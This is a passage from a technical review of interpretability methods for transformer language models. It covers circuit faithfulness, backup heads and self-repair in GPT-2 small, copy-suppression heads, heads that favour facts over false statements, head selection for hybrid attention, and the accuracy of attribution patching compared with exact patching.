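| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | At "to", take over from the name movers after their removal |

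The circuit has 26 heads, each kept only at the positions where it has a role, which amounts to 1.1 per cent of all combinations of head and position. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLP layers, the logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, giving a faithfulness of 87 per cent. The circuit does depend on the MLP layers, since removing all but the first of them from the model lowered the logit difference to −1.1.

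High faithfulness is weak evidence that the list of heads is right. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, without the backup heads, the negative heads or the less distinct ones, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the circuit of 26. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and comparing the results. The results stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst cases found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the circuit evidently lacks some of what the model can use.

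### What patching whole layers would show

Wang and colleagues' map implies that if whole attention layers were patched, roughly layers 0, 3, 5 and 6 should matter at the second "John", and layers 7 to 11 at "to". They didn't run this experiment, but from such a result a researcher could infer that the model detects the repeated name in the early layers and uses that information at the end of the sentence in the later ones.

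The layer scores wouldn't show that the model detects the repetition by two routes, one through the duplicate-token heads and the other through the previous-token and induction heads. They also wouldn't show that layers 7 and 8 work mainly by changing where later heads attend. Path patching tests whether one head's effect passes through another, while layer numbers alone only tell us which heads come earlier.

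Layer 10 contains six of the 26 heads: one name mover, four backup heads and the negative head 10.7. After Wang and colleagues removed 11.10 from the circuit, also removing 10.7 raised the logit difference from 3.13 to 4.07. Layer 11 has two backup heads and 11.10, but no name mover. Layer 11's score could suggest that the whole layer works against the right answer, although its two backup heads can help produce that answer.

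### Backup heads and self-repair

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues removed the three they had found, all at once. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated the path patching with the three heads removed and found that other heads now raised the logit of "Mary" and that 10.7 had switched from lowering the logit difference to raising it. They labelled eight of the heads backup name movers, using a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mostly to "John".

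A researcher who relied on ablation would conclude that the name movers hardly matter, although they make the largest direct contributions to the answer. The same problem affects single heads, which may be why Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a much smaller effect for head 9.9 by noising than by denoising.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backups. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers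 changed.

After the removal, a later attention layer often raised the right answer's logit more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the model's top token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, the figure Heimersheim and Nanda cite. McGrath and colleagues worked with whole layers, so their results can't show which heads took over.

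Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed one head at a time and used general text instead of a single task. In their main experiment, they resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens from its training data. They define

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

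Suppose a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so later components compensated for 60 per cent of the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many late heads across several model families. On average it was incomplete, but it varied so much from token to token that removing a head sometimes improved the prediction. A fixed correction, such as multiplying every ablation score by the same factor, would therefore not work.

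Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from another component taking over. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the normalisation amplifies whatever remains. By a rough estimate, this offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. How often the stream shrinks also depends on the ablation method. Among the 2 per cent of tokens where one head in a smaller Pythia model contributed most, removing it shrank the stream on 91 per cent under resampling ablation, 99 per cent under mean ablation and 100 per cent under zero ablation.

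Rushing and Nanda also observed GPT-2 small's backup name movers copying names in ordinary text, with no head removed. "Backup" therefore describes what these heads do on Wang and colleagues' prompts, not a fixed role. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can perform the same task, and that the earliest head to perform it also signals to later heads that it is done.

A 2026 experiment supports a simpler account of the largest response in this circuit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied the strength of the name movers' signal instead of removing it. They used 300 pairs of prompts that differ by an exchange of the two names, and moved the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 by degrees from their values on one prompt to their values on the other. For each later head, they then fitted

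contribution = a + γλ

where λ is 1 at the original value, 0 halfway and −1 at the other prompt's value. A head that switched on only after a loss would stay flat at first and then rise. A negative γ with a straight line means instead that the head contributes less the stronger the name movers' signal is, even in an intact model.

Seven of the ten later heads they tested fitted a straight line, and γ was negative for all seven. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, followed by the backup head 11.2 at −0.13. So when the name movers lose their signal, much of the apparent repair comes from 10.7 no longer opposing them. This fits its general tendency to lower the score of tokens the model is already about to predict. Two of the heads Wang and colleagues called backups, 10.1 and 10.6, didn't measurably respond.

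The test has limits. Ahmad and colleagues left the third name mover, 10.0, free to respond, and one of their ten heads, 11.6, isn't among Wang and colleagues' 26. Without the undamaged runs, two of the seven heads no longer passed. Still, the result is a good reason to measure the later heads before removing anything, since a head that gains influence after an ablation may only have stopped suppressing the answer.

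Self-repair is less of a problem for identifying which heads belong in a circuit than for measuring each head's effect. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads have far larger effects than the rest, so they usually stand out even when later components hide part of their effect. Heads near the cut-off are most likely to be misclassified.

### How the corruption and the metric change the list

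Zhang and Nanda repeated their single-head sweep with different metrics and corruptions. They varied which names they altered, and either replaced a name with another or added random noise to its vector representation.

| Names altered | Corruption | Metric | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second "John" | Replacement | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
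| Second "John" | Replacement | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Second "John" | Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Opening names | Replacement | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Opening names | Replacement | Probability | 9.9 | None |
| Opening names | Noise | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |
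| Opening names | Noise | Probability | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | None |

The choice of which names to alter affects the results most. Altering the opening names reveals the name movers but none of the heads from earlier stages. The eight rows together contain 11 of Wang and colleagues' 26 heads. The missing 15 include the two previous-token heads and all eight backup name movers, which have little effect while the name movers work.

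Head 0.10 helps to detect the repeated name, but it appears to hurt the answer when Zhang and Nanda corrupt the prompt with noise and measure the effect by probability. They think noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean prompts, the name movers' average attention to "Mary" was 0.58. With noise on the second "John", it fell to 0.26, close to the 0.21 on the first "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads' values then recovered only about half of the logit difference, but it recovered all of it when the name had been replaced instead. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing names and measuring the logit difference.

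These comparisons take the list of 26 heads as the standard, but that list also depends on method. Wang and colleagues put corrupted values into clean runs, used prompts with three new names and followed particular paths. Any of these choices could explain why only one of the two studies detects a given head.

### Inputs the circuit was not built from

Wang and colleagues used their map to predict when the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence that mentions "Mary" again, like "Mary was tired", between the opening clause and the clause about the gift. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on the ordinary prompts. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone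 wasn't the cause.

This supports the idea that repetition matters, but it shows that the simplest summary of the circuit is incomplete. In that summary, the model lists the names, discards any that are repeated and outputs the one that remains. With both names repeated, none would remain, yet the model still preferred "Mary" 77 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues noted that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not explain the rest.

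A stricter test is whether the circuit gives the model's answer on each prompt, including when the model is wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, ran GPT-2 small on 100,000 new prompts from the 15 templates and found 884 errors. Under mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 on their scale and agreed with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2 per cent of the errors. Since there were only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 84.8 per cent. Errors make up less than 1 per cent of prompts, so this mismatch has little effect on an average over all of them. Zhang and colleagues cite Niels uit de Bos and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who showed in 2024 that average scores can hide large disagreements between a circuit and its model on individual inputs.

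The gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. This suggests that the gap is not fully explained by errors being close calls, which any small disturbance might reverse. Zhang and colleagues then searched for heads to add to the circuit, adding each at particular token positions. With 63 additions, agreement on the errors rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on a separate set of 26,000 prompts, and agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure raised agreement on the errors to at most 41.3 per cent, so the improvement depended on which heads they added.

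The heads missing from the original circuit mostly act through the heads already in it. Zhang and colleagues took the 137 errors that the larger circuit newly reproduced and passed only its altered S-inhibition signal to the original circuit's name movers. This produced the wrong name in 120 cases. The object in the sentence often contributed to the error. When they replaced what the added heads read from the object with information from the word "snack", the circuit went back to the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. Wang and colleagues' account gives the object no role, so it describes how the model usually reaches the right name but omits context that sometimes leads it to the wrong one.

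*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) tested the task in GPT-2 small and five larger models, using the original 15 templates and 27 new sentence frames with 40 new names. It looked for small sets of directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, and reversing the signal along them reversed the answer in all six models. In most of the models, removing those directions at only the second mention of the subject or only the end of the sentence left much of the ability intact, while removing them at both reduced it to near chance. The duplicate-token, induction, S-inhibition and name mover heads write at these two positions. This agreement supports the broad route that Wang and colleagues mapped, but it can't confirm the individual heads, because many heads can write along the same directions.

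A search for the smallest adequate set of heads finds far fewer than 26. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) used twelve templates and 149 names. In GPT-2 small, three heads were enough to reach the paper's threshold of 0.9, although no single head scored above 0.073 and no pair above 0.466. Ranking heads individually would have given little sign that three together could score so high. At a stricter threshold of 0.95, GPT-2 small needed four heads from the pool of candidates, while five models of the same size, which Stanford researchers had trained from different random starting points, needed only two or three. The number of heads in a circuit depends on whether a researcher wants the fewest that can reach a given score or all those that take part, and it can vary between training runs.

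## Opposing heads in one layer when a prompt contradicts a known fact

In the Mary and John task, head 10.7 of GPT-2 small lowers the score of the right name. When a prompt states something false, the same head pushes the model towards the true answer. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) examines how models come to repeat a false statement or recall the fact, first layer by layer and then head by head. Jin's doctoral thesis, *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2024), reprints the study as an example of interpreting a model through its internal states.

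### The prompts and the layer-level result

A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple". Ortu and colleagues tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 32 layers of 32 heads, on 10,000 such prompts each. The facts came from CounterFact, which pairs each true answer with a plausible false one. Both answers had to be single tokens, and each model's set was meant to include only facts it completed correctly without the false statement. With the false statement included, GPT-2 small preferred the false word on 96 per cent of the prompts and Pythia on about 70 per cent.

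Ortu and colleagues measured contributions with direct logit attribution, not patching. They scored each component by its direct contribution to the false word's logit minus its direct contribution to the true word's, so a positive score means the component promotes the false word over the true one.

In GPT-2 small, attention layers 0 to 4 score close to zero, and most of the later ones favour the false word. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found peaks of about 1.3 in attention layers 7 and 9, while no MLP layer exceeded about 0.7. The last attention layer, layer 11, favours the fact, with a score of about −0.8. These layer totals show that the two words compete in the second half of the model and that attention layers affect the outcome more than MLP layers do.

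### Both sides of layer 10

Heads 7.2 and 7.10 together supply 75 per cent of layer 7's positive score, and heads 9.6 and 9.9 supply 65 per cent of layer 9's. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 are name movers in the Mary and John task, where they also copy a word from earlier in the prompt.

In layer 10, heads 10.0 and 10.10 strongly favour the false word, while 10.7 strongly favours the true one. Ortu and colleagues attribute 33 per cent of all negative contributions in the network to 10.7 and 37 per cent to 11.10. Although these shares are similar, 11.10 makes its layer's total clearly negative, whereas 10.0 and 10.10 offset much of 10.7's contribution.

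Some invented scores show how much a total can hide:

| Part of layer 10 | Score (positive favours the falsehood) |
|---|---|
| Head 10.0 | +0.9 |
| Head 10.10 | +0.7 |
| Head 10.7 | −1.2 |
| The other nine heads together | +0.1 |
| Whole layer | +0.5 |

The layer's total, 0.5 towards the falsehood, is smaller in magnitude than the score of any of the three strong heads. Head 10.7 pushes towards the fact by 1.2, and the rest of the layer pushes towards the falsehood by 1.7, so the total understates the second push and doesn't show the first. A researcher who wanted more true answers and knew only the total might weaken the whole layer, which could shift the balance towards the fact by at most 0.5. Multiplying the output of head 10.7 by five would shift it by 4.8.

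A simple check for cancellation is to divide the size of the total by the sum of the sizes of its parts. A result of 1 means that all the heads push the same way, and a result near 0 means that opposing heads offset each other. Here the result is 0.5/2.9, or 0.17. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) uses a score that can be interpreted similarly, in a model that classifies prompts as harmless or as injection attacks (attempts to slip in unauthorised instructions).

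### Strengthening two heads

In GPT-2 small, heads 10.7 and 11.10 both attend from the last token mainly to the false word. Ortu and colleagues multiplied only that attention weight by five in each head, and the share of true answers rose from 4 to 50 per cent. The same change to three heads in Pythia (17.28, 20.18 and 21.8) raised it from 30 to 50 per cent. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads cut true answers from 4.13 to 0.65 per cent. Five worked best of the four factors they tried, so 50 per cent is closer to the best this method can do than to a typical result.

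These heads favour the fact by lowering the false word's logit, not by raising the true word's. On average 10.7 adds −1.13 to the logit of the false word and 11.10 adds −1.05, the two lowest values of any head in the model. If all of this comes from attention to the false word, multiplying the attention by five lowers the logit by a further

4 × (1.13 + 1.05) = 8.72

before later components and the final normalisation respond. This is a large change, since the logits of the two words end up at around 15.

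Suppressing the false answer doesn't guarantee that the model gives the true one. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:") and applied the same change to GPT-2 small. Out of 4,329 prompts, false answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the other 1,403 prompts, the model now gave some other word. They report that 94 per cent of answers were true, but this excludes those 1,403 prompts, and the share across all prompts is 64 per cent.

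They also found that GPT-2 small gave the true answer without the false statement on only 5,179 of its 10,000 original prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only prompts that passed this test. Pythia did so on 9,137 of its prompts. The main results held on properly filtered prompts. Across 6,098 of these, strengthening the two heads raised GPT-2 small's share of true answers from 5 to 46 per cent.

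The choice of topics matters more. Over half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about cars or computers, and most of these already contained the true answer because the product's name begins with its maker's name, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". After the change to the two heads, true answers outnumbered false ones only in these two categories and in one about the internet and telecoms. The 50 per cent is an average over this particular mix of topics, and prompts about films or law would have given a much lower figure.

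The approach also worked poorly in Llama-3.1-8B, a newer model, where Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false word. Neither switching that head off nor strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true word had much effect, with true answers rising from 15 to 22 per cent. The work may be spread over more heads in this model, or the important heads may act through later components, an indirect effect that direct logit attribution would miss. Patching could help decide between these explanations.

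### One action behind three labels

Wang and colleagues called 10.7 a negative name mover because it worked against the right answer, while in Ortu and colleagues' study it supports the facts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe a single action that explains both results:

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier occurrence of that word.
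3. The head lowers the word's logit.

| Prompt | Word that 10.7 suppresses | Correct next word | Resulting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" | "Mary" | Negative name mover |
| "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" | "Google" | "Apple" | Supporter of facts |
| "All's fair in love and" | "love" | "war" | Copy-suppression head |

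If head 10.7 lowers the predicted word's logit by 1 in both prompts, the logit difference between the right and wrong answers falls by 1 in the Mary and John sentence, where the predicted word is right, and rises by 1 in the iPhone prompt, where it is wrong. The head can't attend to "Apple" in the iPhone prompt because the word doesn't occur there. The head does the same thing in both prompts, but the sign of its score depends on which word the researcher has marked as correct.

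McDougall and colleagues tested this account in the head's weights and on ordinary text. They first calculated what head 10.7 would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7 per cent of GPT-2's vocabulary, that token was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most. They then calculated where the head would attend if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.7 per cent of the vocabulary, it would attend most to that same token. Both calculations are idealised, because a real position in a text carries information about more than one token.

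For ordinary text, they used OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They deleted everything 10.7 does except copy suppression and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. They then compared this with the shift from mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect:

share explained = 1 − (shift with only copy suppression kept) / (shift with the head ablated)

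The shift is the average KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Copy suppression explained 76.9 per cent of the head's effect, and 88.1 per cent in the 1 per cent of cases where ablation changed the predictions most. It doesn't fully predict when the head will act or how strongly. Still, this result is much better evidence for what the head does than a score on one set of prompts, because it covers the kind of text the model was trained on.

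It also explains why a model would learn to work against its own predictions. Head 10.7 lowers the model's average prediction error across ordinary text, because repeating an earlier word is often a mistake. The Mary and John sentences are unusual because the repeated word is always right. McDougall and colleagues also tested repeated sequences of random tokens, where copying is again right, and 10.7 worked against the correct token more than any other head in GPT-2 small.

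Head 11.10 also suppresses copied words. When a researcher ablates head 10.7, the copied word remains strongly predicted and 11.10 suppresses it more, which is a case of self-repair.

A change of sign between tasks doesn't always have such a simple explanation. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) examines heads that carry information about a task the model has to infer from examples in its prompt. Some of these heads raise the right answer, and others, called cancellers, lower it. One canceller, head 11.4, works against the right answer in two tasks that follow a rule but supports it in an antonym task, where ablating the head lowers the logit of the correct antonym. The head's effect therefore depends on the content it reads. A researcher needs tests like McDougall and colleagues', not just the signs of the scores, to show that several scores come from a single action.

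### Choosing which heads keep full attention

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used head-level patching to redesign a model, choosing between full and linear attention separately for each head. In full attention, the ordinary kind, every token can read from every earlier one, so the computation needed to process a text grows with the square of its length. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size, which takes much less computation but loses exact details. Many recent models make the choice by layer instead, using full attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest.

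Tan and colleagues worked with Qwen3-1.7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers of 16 heads (448 in total). The model had to find a number or code hidden in a long irrelevant text. The task had five versions, each with eight prompt pairs of about 4,000 tokens. In each pair, the corrupted prompt contained a different value of the same length. The researchers put each head's corrupted output into the clean run and measured the drop in logit difference as a share of the gap between the two prompts. They held later attention layers at their clean values so that later heads couldn't make up for the loss. They then used path patching to find earlier heads that feed the important ones.

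With a cut-off of 0.01, 29 heads (6.5 per cent) were critical for retrieval, and another 407 scored below 0.005. Ten layers contained at least one critical head and several that scored close to zero, so treating all the heads in any of these layers the same way would have been wrong for some of them.

Tan and colleagues patched whole layers first to save computation, then tested single heads only in the layers that passed this screen. The shortcut works if every important head is in a layer with a large total effect. A layer like GPT-2's layer 10 could fail the screen because the effects of its strong heads offset each other.

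The redesigned model keeps full attention in a quarter of the heads, chosen by combining the retrieval scores with scores for general ability, and was retrained with linear attention in the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent for several ways of choosing that quarter. The retrieval columns cover tasks with one hidden item, both in texts within the original model's limit of 32,000 tokens and in longer ones.

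| What keeps full attention | Retrieval, 16,000–32,000 tokens | Retrieval, 64,000–256,000 tokens | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same heads in every layer | 85.6 | 62.6 | 28.7 |
| Random heads from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 | 26.2 |
| The best-scoring heads in each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 | 31.9 |
| The best-scoring heads from the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 | 31.7 |
| Whole layers, same type of linear attention | 47.6 | 7.0 | 16.4 |
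| Whole layers, another type of linear attention | 89.1 | 85.0 | 19.8 |

Heads chosen by patching score did far better than random ones in the same design, so the scores contain useful information. The comparison with whole layers is harder to interpret. Tan and colleagues used layers selected in earlier work instead of ranking layers by patching, so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of measuring heads. The type of linear attention also made a large difference, and with the better type, whole layers did slightly better than selected heads on the longest texts. The head-based model also stored 35 per cent as many keys and values as the original, against 25 per cent for the layer-based ones.

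Choosing individual heads rather than whole layers to keep full attention made it possible to use less of it. With full attention in only an eighth of its heads, the model averaged 54.3 per cent on retrieval across all lengths, close to the 55.6 per cent of the better layer-based model, which kept full attention in a quarter of its layers. On hard reasoning, the head-based model scored 29.5 per cent, compared with 19.8 per cent for the layer-based model.

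That result depended on Tan and colleagues' rule that every layer keep at least one head with full attention. The rule raised single-item retrieval in the longest texts from 58.1 to 81.0 per cent, so the ranking of heads had missed some effect of how they are spread over the layers. Only 6.5 per cent of heads counted as critical, yet the model lost a good deal of accuracy even when 10 per cent kept full attention. Tan and colleagues suggest that the scores may be incomplete or the retraining inadequate. Another possibility is that many heads with tiny individual scores matter together.

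### The case for stopping at layers

Patching whole layers takes far fewer runs than patching individual heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, so a sweep over heads takes 32 times as many runs as a sweep over layers. The saving doesn't apply to direct logit attribution, which needs no patched runs.

Fewer measurements also mean fewer false alarms. If no component had any effect and a researcher used the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 51 of the 1,024 heads would appear to matter by chance, compared with one or two of the 32 layers. A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but it also misses heads with weak effects unless the researcher adds prompts.

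The strongest reason to analyse layers without going down to heads is that an effect may be spread across too many heads to detect in any one of them. Suppose patching a whole layer has an effect of 0.32 and each of its 32 heads contributes 0.01. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so if single prompts are equally noisy in both experiments, measuring a head's effect with the same relative precision as the layer's takes 32², or 1,024, times as many prompts. Fixed cut-offs can also miss spread-out effects. In a layer of Qwen3-1.7B, sixteen heads with effects of 0.008 would all fall below the threshold of 0.01, though together they might account for 0.128.

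Redundancy can hide even large effects. When either of two heads is enough to produce a behaviour, noising just one has no effect, so adding more prompts won't reveal that head's contribution.

*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) studies how often a model uses a name as a shortcut to its answer after the names in a prompt have changed places, and concludes that no single head is responsible. Blocking attention from a marker in the prompt to the name, across four neighbouring layers, reduced the shortcut far more than blocking any set of heads tested. Blocking the same route in layer 16 alone lowered the shortcut rate by 41.2 percentage points, but no single layer matched the four together, so even one layer can be too small a unit for explaining the behaviour.

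The same study also shows how layer totals can mislead. Layer 16 had among the highest summed effects from single-head ablations, both for heads that strengthen the shortcut and for heads that weaken it. Yet mean-ablating all 16 heads in that layer at once lowered the shortcut rate by less than five points, while six other layers passed that mark. Offsetting heads are a likely reason, although blocking one attention route and ablating a whole layer are different interventions.

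Groups of heads in different layers raise similar problems. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five clearest induction heads in each of several models. This destroyed between 3.6 per cent (in GPT-2 large) and 63.7 per cent of the ability being measured. Larger groups did more damage, but in GPT-Neo a random set with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed 97.1 per cent. A large joint effect may mean only that the model can't function without so many heads, so an experiment on a whole layer needs a comparison with other layers or with random sets of the same size.

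Whether to score individual heads after scoring layers depends on the question. Ortu and colleagues asked whether attention or MLP layers contribute more to the choice between fact and falsehood, and at what depth. Layer totals answer that, and scores for 144 heads add little. But the totals couldn't have shown which part of the model to change to get more true answers, because the most useful head in layer 10 works against the rest of its layer. A researcher should also check a layer's heads, at least with direct logit attribution, before ruling the layer out because its total is small. If a layer has a large effect but none of its heads does, the evidence supports a claim about the layer, and it would be a mistake to name its highest-scoring head as the cause.

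## Gradient estimates of head effects compared with exact patching

Exact patching takes one forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for every head on every prompt pair. Attribution patching instead uses gradients to estimate each head's effect, so the number of passes does not grow with the number of heads. Its usefulness depends on how large the errors in these estimates are and which heads they affect.

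### The cost of a sweep

The table counts passes for 1,000 prompt pairs of 20 tokens each. For exact patching, it leaves out the 2,000 passes that record the clean and corrupted runs.

| Model | Heads | Exact patching, all positions together | Exact patching, each position separately | Attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 144,000 | 2.88 million | 3,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 1.02 million | 20.5 million | 3,000 |
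| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 5.12 million | 102.4 million | 3,000 |

A third of the passes in the last column are backward passes, which compute gradients and take about twice as much computation as forward passes. The 3,000 passes therefore take about as much computation as 4,000 forward passes. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* estimates a 30,000-fold speed-up for scoring every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

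Batching and caching make exact patching faster than the table suggests. Batching runs many patched copies of a prompt through the model together. The amount of arithmetic stays the same, but a graphics processor that would otherwise be partly idle finishes it much sooner.

Caching reduces the arithmetic that exact patching requires. One stored clean run supplies the patches for every head. A patch leaves earlier layers unchanged, so the patched run can start from the stored residual stream at the patched layer, which saves nearly half the computation on average. If the patch changes only the last token position, the model can reuse the stored keys and values of all earlier positions and recompute only the last one. For a 20-token prompt, this cuts the remaining work to about a twentieth. With both savings, the 144,000 passes in GPT-2 small take about as much arithmetic as 3,900 full passes,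 roughly the same as attribution patching. In Llama-3.1-70B, exact patching still takes about 30 times as much arithmetic as attribution patching.

Screening whole layers first, as Tan and colleagues did, also saves passes, at the risk of missing a layer whose heads offset each other.

### Attribution patching

Let a be a head's output on the corrupted prompt and a + δ its output on the clean prompt. Let M(a) be the logit difference as a function of that output, with the rest of the corrupted run left to respond as usual. Exact patching measures

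effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

The gradient g lists how fast M changes when each number in the head's output changes slightly. Attribution patching assumes that these rates stay constant over the whole distance from a to a + δ:

estimated effect = g · δ

Suppose the output has three numbers, the patch changes them by δ = (0.5, −1, 2), and the gradient is g = (0.8, 0.1, 0.3). The estimate is g · δ = 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9. If the clean and corrupted logit differences are 6 apart, the normalised effect is 0.9 / 6 = 0.15.

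The procedure takes three passes per prompt pair:

1. Run the clean prompt and store every head's output.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run a backward pass from the corrupted run's logit difference, which gives the gradient for every head at once.

The rest of the calculation is one subtraction and one dot product per head. This version estimates the effect of denoising, while taking the gradient in the clean run estimates the effect of noising. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tried both versions in models that process images and text, and both ranked largely the same heads highest. They were looking for heads that drive an internal feature, not an answer.

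The gradient estimate is exact if everything after the head responds linearly. It is usually more accurate when the change is small relative to the residual stream, and one head's output is usually a small part of that stream. Nanda compared the estimate with exact patching on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small and found that it worked well for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

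Because the estimate is linear, the estimated effects of the heads in a layer always add up to the layer's estimated effect. The real effects don't always add up, so attribution patching can be right about every head but wrong about the layer. In the earlier example where either of two heads is sufficient, the gradient in the corrupted run is 4 for each head. Attribution patching correctly estimates that restoring either head adds 4, but it also estimates that restoring the whole layer adds 8, when the true figure is 4. In the example where both heads are necessary, it correctly estimates 0 for each head but also estimates 0 for the layer, when the true figure is again 4.

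### Edges and averaged gradients

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of heads. Suppose a researcher wants to patch only what a later component v reads from head u. The input to v is a sum that includes u's output, so the patch changes this input by δ_u, the difference between u's clean and corrupted outputs. The linear estimate is

edge score = δ_u · (gradient of M with respect to v's input)

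The same three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every edge. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, timed EAP on the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small with 100 examples. It took 1.6 seconds on one GPU, while patching each edge exactly would take over three million runs.

A gradient from a single point can misestimate an effect if M is flat there and steep further along. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) therefore averages gradients from several points between the two prompts. At each point it sets every component's output to a mixture of its clean and corrupted values, then runs one forward and one backward pass. Ten points take ten forward and ten backward passes, regardless of the number of edges.

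All the components move together here, so each score includes interactions with the others. As Zhang and Wang point out, this differs from measuring the effect of patching one component. In the example where both heads are necessary, the gradient for each head is 0 over the first half of the path and 4 over the second. Where either head is sufficient, the gradient is 4 and then 0. Both average 2, so each head scores 2 in both models, which is its Shapley value rather than the effect of restoring it alone.

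Moving one head at a time avoids this mixing, and with enough points the average converges on the head's exact effect. But using ten points takes ten forward and ten backward passes per head, while exact patching takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang use this version as a benchmark for accuracy and estimate that each task would take about 25 days on one graphics processor for Llama-3.1-8B.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

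In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) patched corrupted values into clean runs and identified two ways attribution patching can miss an important component.

The first is saturation of the softmax that sets a head's attention weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two words, and the first word's score before the softmax is 6 higher than the second's. The first word then gets 99.8 per cent of the attention. Patching its key removes the lead and reduces its share to 50 per cent. At a lead of 6, however, the softmax is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.25 percentage points per unit, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 1.5 points. If the logit difference rises by 4 as the first word's share goes from 0 to 100 per cent, the patch lowers the logit difference by 1.99, while the gradient estimate is a drop of 0.06.

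To correct this, Kramár and colleagues compute the new attention weights directly and use the gradient only for the later computation. In the example, the correction recovers the full 1.99. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. But it corrects only for the head whose query or key changes. A patch to a head's output may also shift the attention of later heads, and the gradient still passes through their softmax.

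The second problem arises when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, giving −4.95, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true figure.

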